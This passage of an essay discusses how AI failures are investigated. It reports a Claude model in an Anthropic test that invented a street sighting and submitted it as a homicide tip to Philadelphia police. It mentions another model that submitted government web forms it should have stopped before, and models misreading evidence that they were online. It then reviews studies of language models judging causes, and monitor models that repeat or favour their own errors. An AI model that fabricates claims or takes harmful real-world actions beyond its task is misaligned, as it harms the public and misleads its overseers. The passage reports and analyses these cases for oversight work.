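The claim was unsupported, because a language model can't have seen anyone in a street in Philadelphia, and the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The test was partly the cause. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. That gap explains how the tip reached the police, but the model invented the sighting. No published comparison appears to show whether other versions would have done the same.

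The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". American drug companies have 15 days to submit their most urgent reports, about a quarter of that time.

The rule for acting early would have been easy to apply here, because anyone who read the transcript would have known that the failure was real, and stopping a test does little harm. But the rule only helps once someone notices the problem, and Anthropic took about two months to notice this one and tell the police. After finding this and other cases, including one in which a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before doing so, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring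 reliably caught such behaviour. The company took this broad, reversible step before it knew how many similar cases its monitoring had missed.

After investigating some cybersecurity incidents that happened during its tests, Anthropic attributed them in September partly to two recurring faults in Claude. The model tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This wider access matters because a company that chooses which transcripts to share can unintentionally limit which causes an investigator finds.

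### Language models as assessors

Reading transcripts takes time, and language models could do some of the work. Nobody appears to have tested whether they can identify the causes of other models' unsupported claims, but four studies published in 2026 tested them on drug reports.

Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tried three small models trained on medical text. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ha and colleagues compared four models from OpenAI and Google, and Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents. The table gives the best result from each study:

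| System | Scale | Same category as the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine LLaMA-3 8B | Naranjo | 64% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2, standard setting | Naranjo | 45% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2, setting tuned for each case | Naranjo | 72% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | WHO-UMC | 80% | 0.64 |
| Four agents and a human scorer | Naranjo | 79% | 0.59 |

These figures overstate how independently the systems worked. The 72% for GPT-5.2 comes from choosing, separately for each case, the temperature at which the model's answers best matched the experts'. A reviewer can't do this for a new report because there are no expert answers to match. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, a person read the agents' evidence and assigned the scores.

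High percentage agreement is also easy to reach when one answer is very common. The experts in the study by Ha and colleagues rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with them 61% of the time. The kappa of 0.64 allows for this. It is lower than the 0.76 among the three experts, although they had practised together on ten other cases. Experts can agree much less without such practice. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior specialists reached a kappa of only 0.05.

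The four agents did worst at judging whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, with a kappa of 0.27. GPT-5.2 was also weak on this question, with a kappa of 0.18. This weakness may matter less for AI failures, because an automated system can test whether a document or an instruction caused the failure instead of having to judge. For example, it can remove the document, re-run the conversation 200 times and count how often the failure recurs.

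GPT-5.2 did worst on the question about timing, where its kappa was only 0.01. Most of the drug reports didn't say when the patient had started treatment, so the experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases. The model often gave two points anyway because it inferred from the rest of the report that the timing fitted. It treated a guess as a fact, which is the kind of failure it might have to judge. A reviewer who relied on its score would have passed on an unsupported claim about the cause.

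A model that checks the output of a similar model may make the same errors. If one copy of a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, a second copy will probably accept that date. Models may also favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries more highly than human judges did, and that this preference grew when the researchers trained the models to recognise their own writing.

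A judge model from another developer is less likely to repeat the monitored model's errors, though models trained on much of the same text will share some. Giving the judge the source document and the log is safer, because it then has to compare texts instead of relying on what it learned in training. The operators can also plant known failures among the cases to measure how many the judge misses.

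Models are attractive mainly because they are fast. Every response in the study by Ha and colleagues arrived within two minutes, and in the insurer's case, cutting the investigation from two weeks to a day changed the decision. Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort reports, with experts reviewing those that the model calls "possible". But of the cases that experts had called "possible", their best model gave only 28% the same label. It called 41% "unlikely" and most of the rest "probable", so under this scheme, most of the doubtful cases would never reach an expert.
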